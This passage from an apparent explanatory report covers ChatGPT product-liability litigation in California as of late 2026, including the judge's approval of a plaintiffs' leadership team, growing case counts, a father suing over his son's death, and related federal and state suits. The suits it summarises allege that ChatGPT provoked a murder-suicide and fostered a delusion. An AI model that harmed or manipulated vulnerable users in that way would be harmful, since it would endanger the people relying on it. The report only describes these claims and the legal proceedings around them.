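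In August 2026 the trial judge, Ethan P. Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. The defendants now include Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

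The proceeding has grown quickly. Lanier Law Firm counted 19 cases when it announced Rachel Lanier's appointment as one of the lead lawyers. The San Francisco Focal put the number at 33 on 1 December 2026, but that figure comes from a single local report. One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. The lawyers said the first eight cases all concerned GPT-4o, but OpenAI had retired that model from ChatGPT before Mathias died, so the cases no longer all concern the same model.

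In a related federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the suit should be dismissed because of the separate case in state court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Florida Attorney General is suing to hold Altman personally liable, and that eight more states filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October.

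As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on a demurrer in the seven cases, and no announced trial date or settlement. It is unclear how much evidence the two sides have exchanged since the stay. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect both sides to challenge each other's experts under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. A psychiatrist who blames ChatGPT for a delusion would have to explain to Schulman how they ruled out an illness that began on its own.
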